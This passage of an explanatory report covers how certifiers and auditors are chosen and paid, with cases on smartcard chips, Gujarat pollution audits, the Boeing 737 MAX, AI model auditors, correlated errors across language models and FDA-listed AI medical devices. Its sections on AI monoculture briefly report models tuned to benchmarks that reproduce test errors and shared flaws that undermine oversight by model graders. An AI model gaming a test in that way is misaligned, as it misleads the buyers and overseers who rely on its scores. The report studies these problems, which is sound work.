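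In another case, certifiers archived four certificates after a vulnerability was discovered, then quickly issued new ones using the old evaluation results. This kind of case is rare, but old parts remain in use for a long time. In 268 cases, active products still relied on a product when its certificate was archived, and it took more than a year on average until none did.

To keep inherited results from going stale, Germany and the Netherlands require a new evaluation of the oldest certificate in a composite product every 18 months. Among the new smartcard certificates studied, only 1% of Dutch ones referenced a certificate that was past this limit at the time of issue, compared with 23% of German ones. Some re-evaluations may not have been published, so the true German figure could be lower. Still, the two countries appear to apply the same written rule very differently, and a buyer who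 sees only the certificate would not know.

### What a fix costs

A manufacturer can make small changes to a certified product with a short report, but a significant change requires another formal evaluation. Infineon told Roche on 26 July 2024 that it had a working fix for EUCLEAK. As far as Roche knew, the corrected library had not passed an evaluation when Roche published the flaw on 3 September. Between those dates, buyers who had to use a certified version of Infineon's library could get only the flawed one. Infineon's replacement for the ROCA code was also awaiting certification when the company announced it in 2017.

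BSI later issued three new certificates for updated Infineon chips of the kind that protect computers, according to heise online. *EUCLEAK*, a March 2025 conference talk (Roche, 2025), listed corrected library versions for all of the company's newer chip families but none for the oldest, the one in the affected YubiKeys. Most chips already in use cannot be updated, so they will keep the flaw until their owners replace them.

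The cost of re-evaluation can also tempt manufacturers to change the certificate instead of the product. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky and colleagues found vendors who responded to a vulnerability by narrowing what the certificate covered. A certificate can also be narrow from the start. The report for one certified network camera stated that "attackers have no chance to connect any malicious devices" to its local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera against such an attack. A buyer would need to read the documents to learn this.

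### Did evaluation make the products safer?

*Sec-certs* describes a conflict of interest in which manufacturers pay the laboratories that evaluate their products. But honest laboratories could have missed both flaws, so neither is evidence that a laboratory ignored a problem to please a client.

There is also little evidence that certification made buyers stop testing chips, since few could have tested them anyway. ROCA is a partial exception, because finding it took a large batch of keys and some statistics, and a government ordering hundreds of thousands of cards could have commissioned that work. The flaw was in certified devices for about five years before anyone reported it.

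The best evidence that evaluation helps comes from matching certificates to the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. Janovsky and colleagues found that products certified at higher assurance levels tended to have less severe flaws, with a rank correlation of −0.28 (0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). The number of flaws was hardly related to the level. The link with severity may exist only because manufacturers who were already careful chose the higher levels. The comparison also leaves out smartcards, because their makers rarely report flaws to that database.

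## Who pays and appoints the certifier: Gujarat's pollution audits and the Boeing 737 MAX

Chipmakers pay the laboratories that evaluate their chips, and bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, but neither case shows what the certifier would have concluded if somebody else had chosen and paid it. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat does, because researchers changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at half of a group of industrial plants and kept the existing arrangement at the rest.

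### Auditors hired by the plants they audited

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the High Court required outside audits of the most polluting industries, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, a research funder that supported the experiment. An auditor had to measure each plant's air and water pollution three times a year and report to the state's pollution control board.

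The court tried to keep the auditors honest. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify firms that filed false reports. But each plant still chose its own auditor and paid it directly.

By 2009 the board, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

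### The experiment

The researchers worked with the board on all 473 plants that were due for audits in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within two weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

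Late in the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table shows the share of soot and dust readings from boiler chimneys that fell just under the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter, between 75% and 100% of it.

| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Colleges' readings just under the limit |
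|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers | 39% | 14% |

At plants that hired their own auditors, the colleges found 59% of readings above the limit, while the auditors had reported 7%. If the plants had cleaned their smoke just enough to comply, the colleges' readings would have clustered under the limit, as the auditors' did.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%.

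Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when the researchers had assigned and paid them than when a plant had. The false reports therefore came mainly from how auditors were chosen and paid, not from a shortage of honest or competent firms. Stricter vetting would not have fixed this, and governments that rely on a registry of approved auditors risk the same problem.

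### Emissions

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. It was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the researchers' own network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reduction, mostly in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The board's penalties explain this, because an honest report changed a plant's behavior only if the board was likely to act on it. The board seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for exceeding a limit by less than 50%, but it did so in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

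The estimate also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think those readings were real.

### Which part of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. But higher pay alone would probably have done little. Doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the new system raised the average fee by only about 21,000. An auditor who expected no consequences would have earned more by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings.

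The repeat visits made lenient reporting risky. If each visit has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who makes 15 visits has only a 3.5% chance (0.8^15) of never being rechecked. Rechecks would have been less effective without random assignment, because plants would still have favored auditors known to be lenient. Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy also helped. Reported pollution under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when those payments began, although this comparison was over time and not randomized.

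Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They caution that two years may be too short to judge it, because the people doing the rechecks could eventually collude with the auditors.

### The reform without the rechecks

The board's leadership approved the reform in 2012, but the reform also needed the court's permission and took effect only in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed fee.

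J-PAL says that the board has made the tested reforms part of its strategy, but 3ie found in 2019 that nobody was carrying out the most expensive part, repeating readings on site. Officials checked the auditors' paperwork instead. A former official said that the board had adopted only the few suggestions that were "practicable". Without repeat readings, the board lacks the comparison that exposed the false reports.

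Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the model but did not adopt it. National rules issued in 2025 may spread parts of it. The rules provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. A government-appointed agency will certify the auditors and monitor their performance, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*.

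### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

Gujarat's auditors at least worked for firms separate from the plants they audited. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approved the plane in March 2017.

The FAA has long delegated certification work because it has never had enough engineers to do it all. It used to choose the engineers at each manufacturer who did this work, and they reported to FAA staff. A 2005 rule let a manufacturer set up its own certification unit, choose the members and manage them. Boeing received this authority in 2009. Its unit grew to about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of a few dozen oversaw them.

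The Transportation Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, warned about the arrangement well before the crashes. In 2011 the inspector general's office reported that the arrangement had reduced the FAA's role in choosing the people who acted on the agency's behalf. In 2012 investigators found that FAA managers had not always supported employees who tried to hold Boeing accountable. A 2015 report found that one manufacturer was approving about 90% of the design decisions on its own aircraft, and that the FAA did not focus its oversight on the riskiest work. Congress nevertheless passed a law in early October 2018 encouraging the FAA to delegate more.

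A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS responded to a false reading from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down. During development, Boeing had made MCAS about four times as powerful as first planned. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that FAA specialists had not fully understood the system and would probably have examined it more closely if they had. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

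According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report, 39% of the employees doing this work who responded to an internal Boeing survey in 2016 had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing engineers had more to lose from honest reporting than Gujarat's auditors did, because they might lose their careers and not just a client.

### How much to blame delegation

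Delegation is only part of the explanation. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and a regulator that did all the work itself could also have been deceived. The FAA also made its own mistakes. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in 2020 that delegation was sound and had contributed to an excellent safety record. In the nine years before the first crash, accidents on large US airlines killed one passenger.

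Ending delegation would also have been expensive. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that it would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The inspector general's reports are better evidence against how the FAA delegated than against delegation itself. The engineers worked under Boeing's managers, and the FAA had too few people to check their work.

Congress took roughly this view in December 2020, when it kept delegation but gave the FAA more control. The FAA must now approve each engineer a manufacturer picks for its certification unit, and supervisors who interfere with these engineers face fines. Before delegating work on a critical system, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. In 2022 Congress relaxed the law's deadline for modern cockpit alerts so that the FAA could still approve two new versions of the MAX, but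 it required Boeing to add other safety features.

The 2020 law also set up an expert panel, which reported in 2024 that Boeing had made retaliation against its certifying engineers harder but not impossible. Boeing's managers could still influence the engineers' salaries and layoff rankings.

Since 2019 the FAA had also inspected each new MAX itself before issuing the plane's airworthiness certificate. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume inspecting and certifying some planes, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. The FAA can now compare the defects that each finds, much as the researchers in Gujarat compared auditors with engineering colleges.

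### Who pays AI auditors, and who lets them in

Organizations that assess AI models depend on philanthropy and payments from the developers they assess, according to Brundage and colleagues. The six companies that promised the White House they would hire safety auditors by the end of 2026 will choose their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system.

Gujarat's plants could choose their auditors, but the law required them to let one in. AI developers mostly take part in audits voluntarily, and they decide who sees a model before release and what information comes with it. An auditor who publishes a harsh report may be denied access to the next model. Paying auditors from a central pool would not remove the pressure to be lenient unless the law also guaranteed access.

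Assessors and developers often draw on the same people, too. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on specialized safety assessments of the most capable models at the end of 2025. Many experts in the field own shares in the developers, and the developers are obvious employers for anyone with these skills. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems, which brings in expertise but means that a competitor does the assessment.

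### What independence would cost a small field

The paper proposes safeguards from accounting and other industries. The table lists the main ones and the probable drawbacks of each for such a small field.

| Safeguard | Likely cost |
|---|---|
| Lead auditors own no shares in the developer | Excludes many experts, and former employees of private companies cannot easily sell their shares |
| Waiting period between working for a developer and auditing it | Sidelines the people who know its systems best |
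| No large share of an auditor's income from one client | Hard to meet when there are so few clients |
| No consulting for companies under audit | Removes income that could support a young organization |
| Payment by someone other than the developer | Takes few experts, but needs a payer and probably a law |
| A second auditor repeats some of the work | Takes experts away from first audits |

Other professions often limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client to 10% or 15%. An auditor whose clients all pay the same needs at least seven clients to stay under 15%, and eleven to stay under 10%. An auditor whose only income came from the six companies in the White House agreement would break both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could find other kinds of clients.

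As a compromise on waiting periods, the paper proposes letting a developer's recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such ties to the developer. Because the lead auditor might then be a front for the people who understand the system, the paper suggests that lead auditors sign their findings.

Changing who pays the certifier would require the fewest experts. Possible payers include insurers, a regulator-run pool, an industry levy and businesses that use the models in high-stakes work. The paper favors none of them yet because there is little evidence, but it asked for progress by the end of 2026. Insurers want accurate assessments of the losses they cover but have less reason to care about a disaster too large for any policy.

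Random assignment would be harder to copy for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, all doing the same standard measurements. AI assessors specialize, for example in deception or biological weapons, and if only one or two organizations can assess a particular risk, there is little to randomize. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as AI auditors would.

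Rechecks would be the most valuable safeguard to copy, but also one of the most expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit costs between $300,000 and $600,000. Repeating one audit in five would add an average of $60,000 to $120,000 per audit. A saved copy of a model is easier to retest than a chimney, because the second auditor can examine exactly the same model. But the engineering colleges had a standard method for measuring soot, and there is no equivalent for the overall risk of an AI system. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that experts disagree about how best to estimate the harm an AI system might cause. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different conclusions, and an overseer could easily mistake leniency for reasonable disagreement. Rechecks would work better for narrower claims,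 such as whether a developer ran the tests it described and got the scores it published.

### Can reputation do the job instead?

Some would object that these safeguards remove what makes an auditor good. A client's fees pay for skilled staff, and repeated work with one company teaches an auditor where its problems are likely to be. Boeing's engineers knew the 737 better than anyone at the FAA. Auditors also have a reputation to protect, as rating agencies argued in their own case.

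There is some evidence that reputation matters to auditors even in Gujarat, where the same researchers found signs that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. Brundage and colleagues cite a little more evidence from accounting research, which found that audits improved when lead auditors had to sign them, as one would expect if auditors care about their reputations.

But reputation did not prevent the false reports in Gujarat, and a reputation for leniency probably encouraged them, since it brings in business when plants choose their auditors and want clean reports. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar finding on credit ratings from a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation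 should work better in markets with only a few large auditors, but point out that it failed even in such a market in the United States.

Reputation can discipline auditors only if someone eventually discovers their mistakes. Gujarat's audits ran for 13 years before anybody systematically compared them with independent readings. AI developers sometimes do not name the outside organizations that tested a model, and confidential contracts hide much of what those organizations did. Publishing auditors' names and rechecking a sample of their work would give accurate auditors a record to show clients and make lenient ones easier to spot.

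## Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Even an honest and well-paid auditor will sometimes miss a flaw. A certifier could limit the damage by approving several models from different developers, so that a flaw in one doesn't harm users of the others. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Researchers call it monoculture when many people rely on one model, or on several that make the same mistakes. Monoculture can be hard to see from outside, as it was when AAA securities from many banks all depended on one forecast of house prices.

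### How a better tool can leave everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

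Suppose three candidates would earn a firm $100,000, $20,000 and nothing a year. A firm's own staff rank them correctly 80% of the time and in reverse order 20% of the time. The algorithm is right 88% of the time. These invented numbers give the following average earnings.

| Who uses the algorithm | Firm using the algorithm | Firm using its own staff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | – | $54,800 each |
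| One firm | $60,080 | $52,080 |
| Both firms | $54,000 each | – |

A firm earns more with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and both end up earning less than if neither had. The algorithm cuts each firm's error rate from 20% to 12%. But because both firms then use the same ranking, they both pass over the best candidate 12% of the time, compared with 4% when they use separate rankings.

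The loss here is about 1.5%, and the losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. The firms lose about 4% in an example with three candidates, and each firm's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551 in an example with three firms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Robert (not Jon) Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), proves that in a more general version the best possible outcome is never more than twice as good as the one that self-interested firms reach. The proof assumes that every source of advice is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. The loss can grow without limit if there is no limit on how far advice can violate this assumption. A hidden flaw that makes a model systematically wrong about some group of people violates it.

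Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, also think the danger has been overstated. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves the same number of people unemployed as separate ones do, though perhaps different people. They accept that a shared algorithm wastes information that different ones would provide. Combining algorithms into one could recover that information, but they are unsure whether doing so is practical.

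These results concern firms competing for a limited pool of people. Hospitals that use the same diagnostic tool have a different problem, because a patient the tool misjudges gains nothing from going to another hospital that uses it. Whether a different tool would help depends on how often real models make the same mistakes.

### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of hundreds of language models on two public sets of multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so the paper measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

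| Set of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance figures are for models that are equally likely to pick any of the wrong options when they err. HELM's questions have three wrong options each, and most of Hugging Face's have nine.

On the Hugging Face questions, two models from the same developer agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and two built on the same architecture, the basic design of the network, agreed about 8 points more often. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. A certifier that approves only the most accurate models may therefore be choosing those whose remaining mistakes are most alike. One Google model and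 one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

A third experiment used 20 models to score 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. In a simulated market, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had picked applicants at random, fewer than 1% would have gone without any interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% did, although some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. The firms hired the best people when they used the latest model from each of five developers. These models made more similar errors than randomly chosen models did, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

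Testers often use one model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues found that the grading models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because a grader accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. A certifier that tests a model with a similar model can therefore miss the flaws that the two share.

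### How much agreement is too much?

Two models can make the same mistakes because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each answer half of a set of questions correctly. If every question is equally hard and the models are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 50% of the questions. If instead half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 10% chance, each model still gets half right overall. But the two now match on 82% of the questions (0.9² + 0.1²), even though their answers to each question are still independent.

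Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the same two sources of questions, allowing for difficulty. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers, so the disagreement is not simply between rival groups.

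The new estimates may miss real monoculture, however, because the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample shares a weakness, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement. The excess reappeared as they added other developers' models. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement.

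Jo and colleagues could not tell which explanation is right for HELM. The evidence was clearer for the Hugging Face models, which come from a wider range of contributors. These models fell into two groups that seemed to follow who had made them and did not match their accuracy or the subjects they were good at. They concluded that some monoculture exists among the Hugging Face models.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. If so, difficulty would not explain the trend, though it could still explain part of the agreement at any one time.

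The baseline helps a certifier choose a remedy more than it helps measure the harm. If two hospitals' models miss the same kind of tumor, patients are harmed equally whether the scans were hard to read or the models shared a flaw. Approving a third model would not have helped if the scans were unclear, but one trained differently might have avoided a shared flaw.

### Forecasts and missing data

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested models on forecasts instead of exam questions. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were made by three different companies and are now old, for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. The standard formula for how many independent forecasters a correlated group is worth is

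k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

This probably overstates how much the models' faults have in common. When an event that nearly everyone thought unlikely happens, all forecasters err in the same direction, even if they worked independently. Spiro did not adjust for this. He cites research in which human forecasters' errors had correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3, but those people were not answering the same questions.

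Spiro also looked for signs that people had begun to copy the models' mistakes. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, he found no effect beyond what new information would explain, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he observed. Before the launch, human forecasters already tended to be overconfident about the same subjects as the models. This comparison covers only five subjects, but it fits the idea that models from different companies make similar mistakes because they learned from the same human writing.

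If AI models make the same mistakes, training more of them on the same material may not help much. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies mathematically how often several models trained on one dataset will all be wrong about the same person. It separates two reasons for error. One is chance in training, such as the model's random starting point. In that case, retraining from a different starting point can give a different answer, and under certain conditions the probability that every model is wrong drops rapidly as more are trained.

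At other times, models make the same mistakes because of their data. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group that a model can learn about only from examples. A dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from the group. If it includes nobody, every model trained on it may fail for all of the group's members. The chance falls to 5% with 3,000 people and to 1% with 4,600. Adding models without adding independent data gives what Cohen and colleagues call "false security".

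When data are limited, they suggest that training two models on separate halves may produce fewer joint failures than training one model on all the data and using it twice. Their proofs cover simple yes-or-no classifiers, and the result about halves assumes that at least one classifier that training could select makes no mistakes. That may not hold for language models, but the point about missing groups does not depend on it.

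### Three causes of correlated failure

Models can fail together for three different reasons, which call for different remedies.

| Cause | Exists without certification? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers use the same model, or models with a shared part | Yes | Use different models |
| Different models make similar mistakes | Yes | Train models on different data |
| Different models passed the same test | No | Vary the tests, or use several certifiers |

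**The same model.** *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* reports an experiment in which two AI agents worked in sequence on each of 18,000 tasks. When both agents were copies of one model, they both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. At that rate, if each copy failed on 10% of tasks, both would fail on about 9.5%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Sharing a component may have a similar effect, as it did with Infineon's security chips. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this the component-sharing hypothesis.

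Markets can produce this kind of concentration without a certifier. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) argue in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that the cost of computing power, skilled staff and data favors a few large suppliers, which could leave banks all dependent on the same models. A certifier makes this worse if it approves only one or two models, or if the cost of approval drives small developers away.

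In the experiment with pairs of agents, replacing one copy with a different model made joint failures significantly less common. Choosing the second model from another company brought no detectable further improvement. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study of twelve models and 224 programming problems, in which letting five models' programs vote on the answer brought less than half the improvement that would have been possible if their mistakes were independent. These results suggest that approving several models spreads the risk, but by less than their number implies.

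A shared test can give otherwise unrelated models the same weaknesses. Suppose ten developers can each make their model safe in only nine of ten areas. Without certification, each might neglect a different area, so a problem in any one area would affect one model in ten. Then a certifier introduces a test that covers nine of the areas. Every developer works on those nine to pass, and all ten models are now weak in the tenth. Each model still has one weak area, but one problem can now affect all of them.

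In this example, the certifier has given developers a reason to create the same flaw, rather than missing one that was already there. Its test results would look excellent, since every model would pass in every area tested.

### Has anyone measured the effect of a shared test?

The argument relies on Goodhart's law, which Danielsson and Uthemann apply to financial regulation. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it to control people's behavior. Something similar happened when bankers adjusted tranches until the software showed AAA. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that AI is especially exposed to this problem because no theory reliably explains which untested situations a model will handle well, whereas a car that survives a crash at 100 km/h should also survive a slower one.

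One experiment gives direct evidence that tuning to a test can narrow a model's abilities. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that researchers chose a model's training data to match a set of common benchmarks. The model came first on those benchmarks but only third on other tasks. This result concerns a single model, so it doesn't show whether rival developers' models grow more alike.

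Speech recognition is a closer comparison. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 freely available speech-to-text models on a popular benchmark of European Parliament recordings. About 3% of the words in the benchmark's official transcripts appear to be wrong. The highest-scoring models often reproduced these mistakes, even when the recording clearly contained something else. When the researchers silenced a number in a recording, some of them still transcribed it correctly.

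Models from different developers had thus learned the same errors from one public test. Reproducing those errors raised their scores, but it did not necessarily make them fail together in ordinary use, because they mostly transcribed accurately when the recordings did not resemble the benchmark. A buyer who relied on the scores would still have overestimated the models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), however, found no statistically significant sign that leading developers had tuned their models to the benchmarks they publicize or reported scores selectively. It compared models' results on those benchmarks with their results on others. Developers may not have done either, or the method may have been too weak to detect tuning. Developers also have more to gain from passing a test that decides whether they may sell a model than from scoring well on a public benchmark.

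Nobody appears to have measured whether official certification makes AI models more alike, though this is a reasonable inference from how developers respond to tests. A certifier would be well placed to check it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that a useful audit has to examine how models' behavior is related, as well as each model separately. Kim and colleagues note that this takes no new data when many models have answered the same questions. To isolate the effect of certification, the certifier would also need questions outside its official test, and answers from before the test became compulsory. If approved models then began to share more wrong answers on those outside questions, and models that did not need approval did not, the test would be the most likely cause.

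## Medical AI: the FDA's list of authorized devices and hospitals' own testing

A shared mistake does much less harm when deployers test a product themselves before relying on it, but in most fields nobody knows how many do. American hospitals are an exception, because a federally funded survey in 2023 and 2024 covered whether they had tested their predictive software on their own patients. Hospitals also use both AI tools that a government agency has reviewed and tools that no agency has reviewed.

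### How the FDA authorizes AI devices

A company generally needs authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell software that reads scans or diagnoses disease. The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614, about three-quarters of them for radiology. The count includes decisions up to 29 June 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Companies can seek authorization through one of three routes.

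| Route | Kind of device | What the maker has to show | Devices on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to one already legally on sale | It is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier device | 1,553 |
| De Novo | New, with low or moderate risk | Standard safeguards are enough to make it safe and effective | 40 |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Clinical evidence that it is safe and effective | 21 |

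About 96% of the devices took the first route. The maker picks an earlier device with the same intended use and shows that any technical differences raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness. This usually doesn't require a new clinical trial. The FDA bases its decision on the information the maker submits.

A new device can therefore rely on an old approval, as a passport application relies on the evaluation of its chip. The new device does not usually contain the old one, so it does not automatically inherit its flaws, but it does inherit the standard of evidence. If the FDA once accepted a device on little evidence, later makers can argue that they need not offer more.

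The review is still more than a formality. In April 2026 the FDA rejected a petition from the developer Harrison.ai to let some makers of radiology software skip it. In its reply, reported in Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency said that for one category of software, it had first put on hold every application it cleared over several years. The reasons always included problems with the performance tests or their results, even though many of the makers had won clearance for similar software before.

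The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice if a product's performance changed. The FDA disagreed. When the software marks a spot on a mammogram, a radiologist often cannot tell without a biopsy whether the mark is correct.

Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. RSNA, a society of radiologists, objected that the exemption would let entirely new products into clinics without review. The FDA's refusal is some evidence against capture, since the exemption would have saved time and money for the companies the agency regulates.

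### What a listing means

According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, every device on the list has met the requirements for sale, including a review of its overall safety and effectiveness. The agency warns that the list is incomplete. It finds devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, so a hospital cannot conclude that an unlisted device lacks authorization. Those summaries leave out most of what manufacturers submitted to the agency.

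The FDA can list a device without evidence that it improves patients' health. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) searched for registered trials of every AI device the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025. It linked only 34 to a trial that followed patients forward in time, and only three to a trial that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. One of its co-authors, Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, called clearance "the beginning of due diligence, not the end" in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. He advised buyers to ask whether the patients in a product's study resembled their own and whom the study had left out. A third of the radiology trials had excluded pregnant women.

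The figure of three makes the evidence look a little worse than it is. Many of these devices measure or sharpen an image, and showing that such a tool saves lives would take an enormous trial. The FDA also sees data that it does not publish, but hospitals can't see those data, so they have to rely on the FDA's judgment or run their own tests.

Mesko found no device on the FDA's list that used generative AI or a large language model as of September 2026. In August, the FDA (2026) had asked for public comment on how it should evaluate and monitor such devices.

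### Recalls of listed devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 listed devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. In a recall, the maker corrects or withdraws a faulty product, and for software the remedy may be an update. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled a total of 182 times. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, which led to 109 recalls covering 935,063 units.

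Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate an earlier study had found for 510(k) devices in general. But the AI devices were unusually new. About a third of those on the list had been authorized since the beginning of 2023, according to yearly counts from IntuitionLabs, so any recall of those devices had to come early. The earlier study covered devices from 2008 to 2017, which had more time for late recalls. Of the AI devices, 96.6% had no recall in their first year.

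The link between recalls and missing evidence is more useful to a buyer. Devices whose public summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the year of clearance, the medical specialty and whether the maker was publicly traded. For example, if 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, about 10% of the others would be. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026), which covers 903 devices, also reports more recalls where information on clinical studies was missing.

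Neither study shows that validation itself prevented recalls. A company that skips it may be careless in other ways, and some companies may have run studies that the summaries don't mention. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of quality, because a device is recalled only after somebody notices a fault. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these companies to launch too quickly. Their products may also be in more hospitals, so more people can notice faults. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

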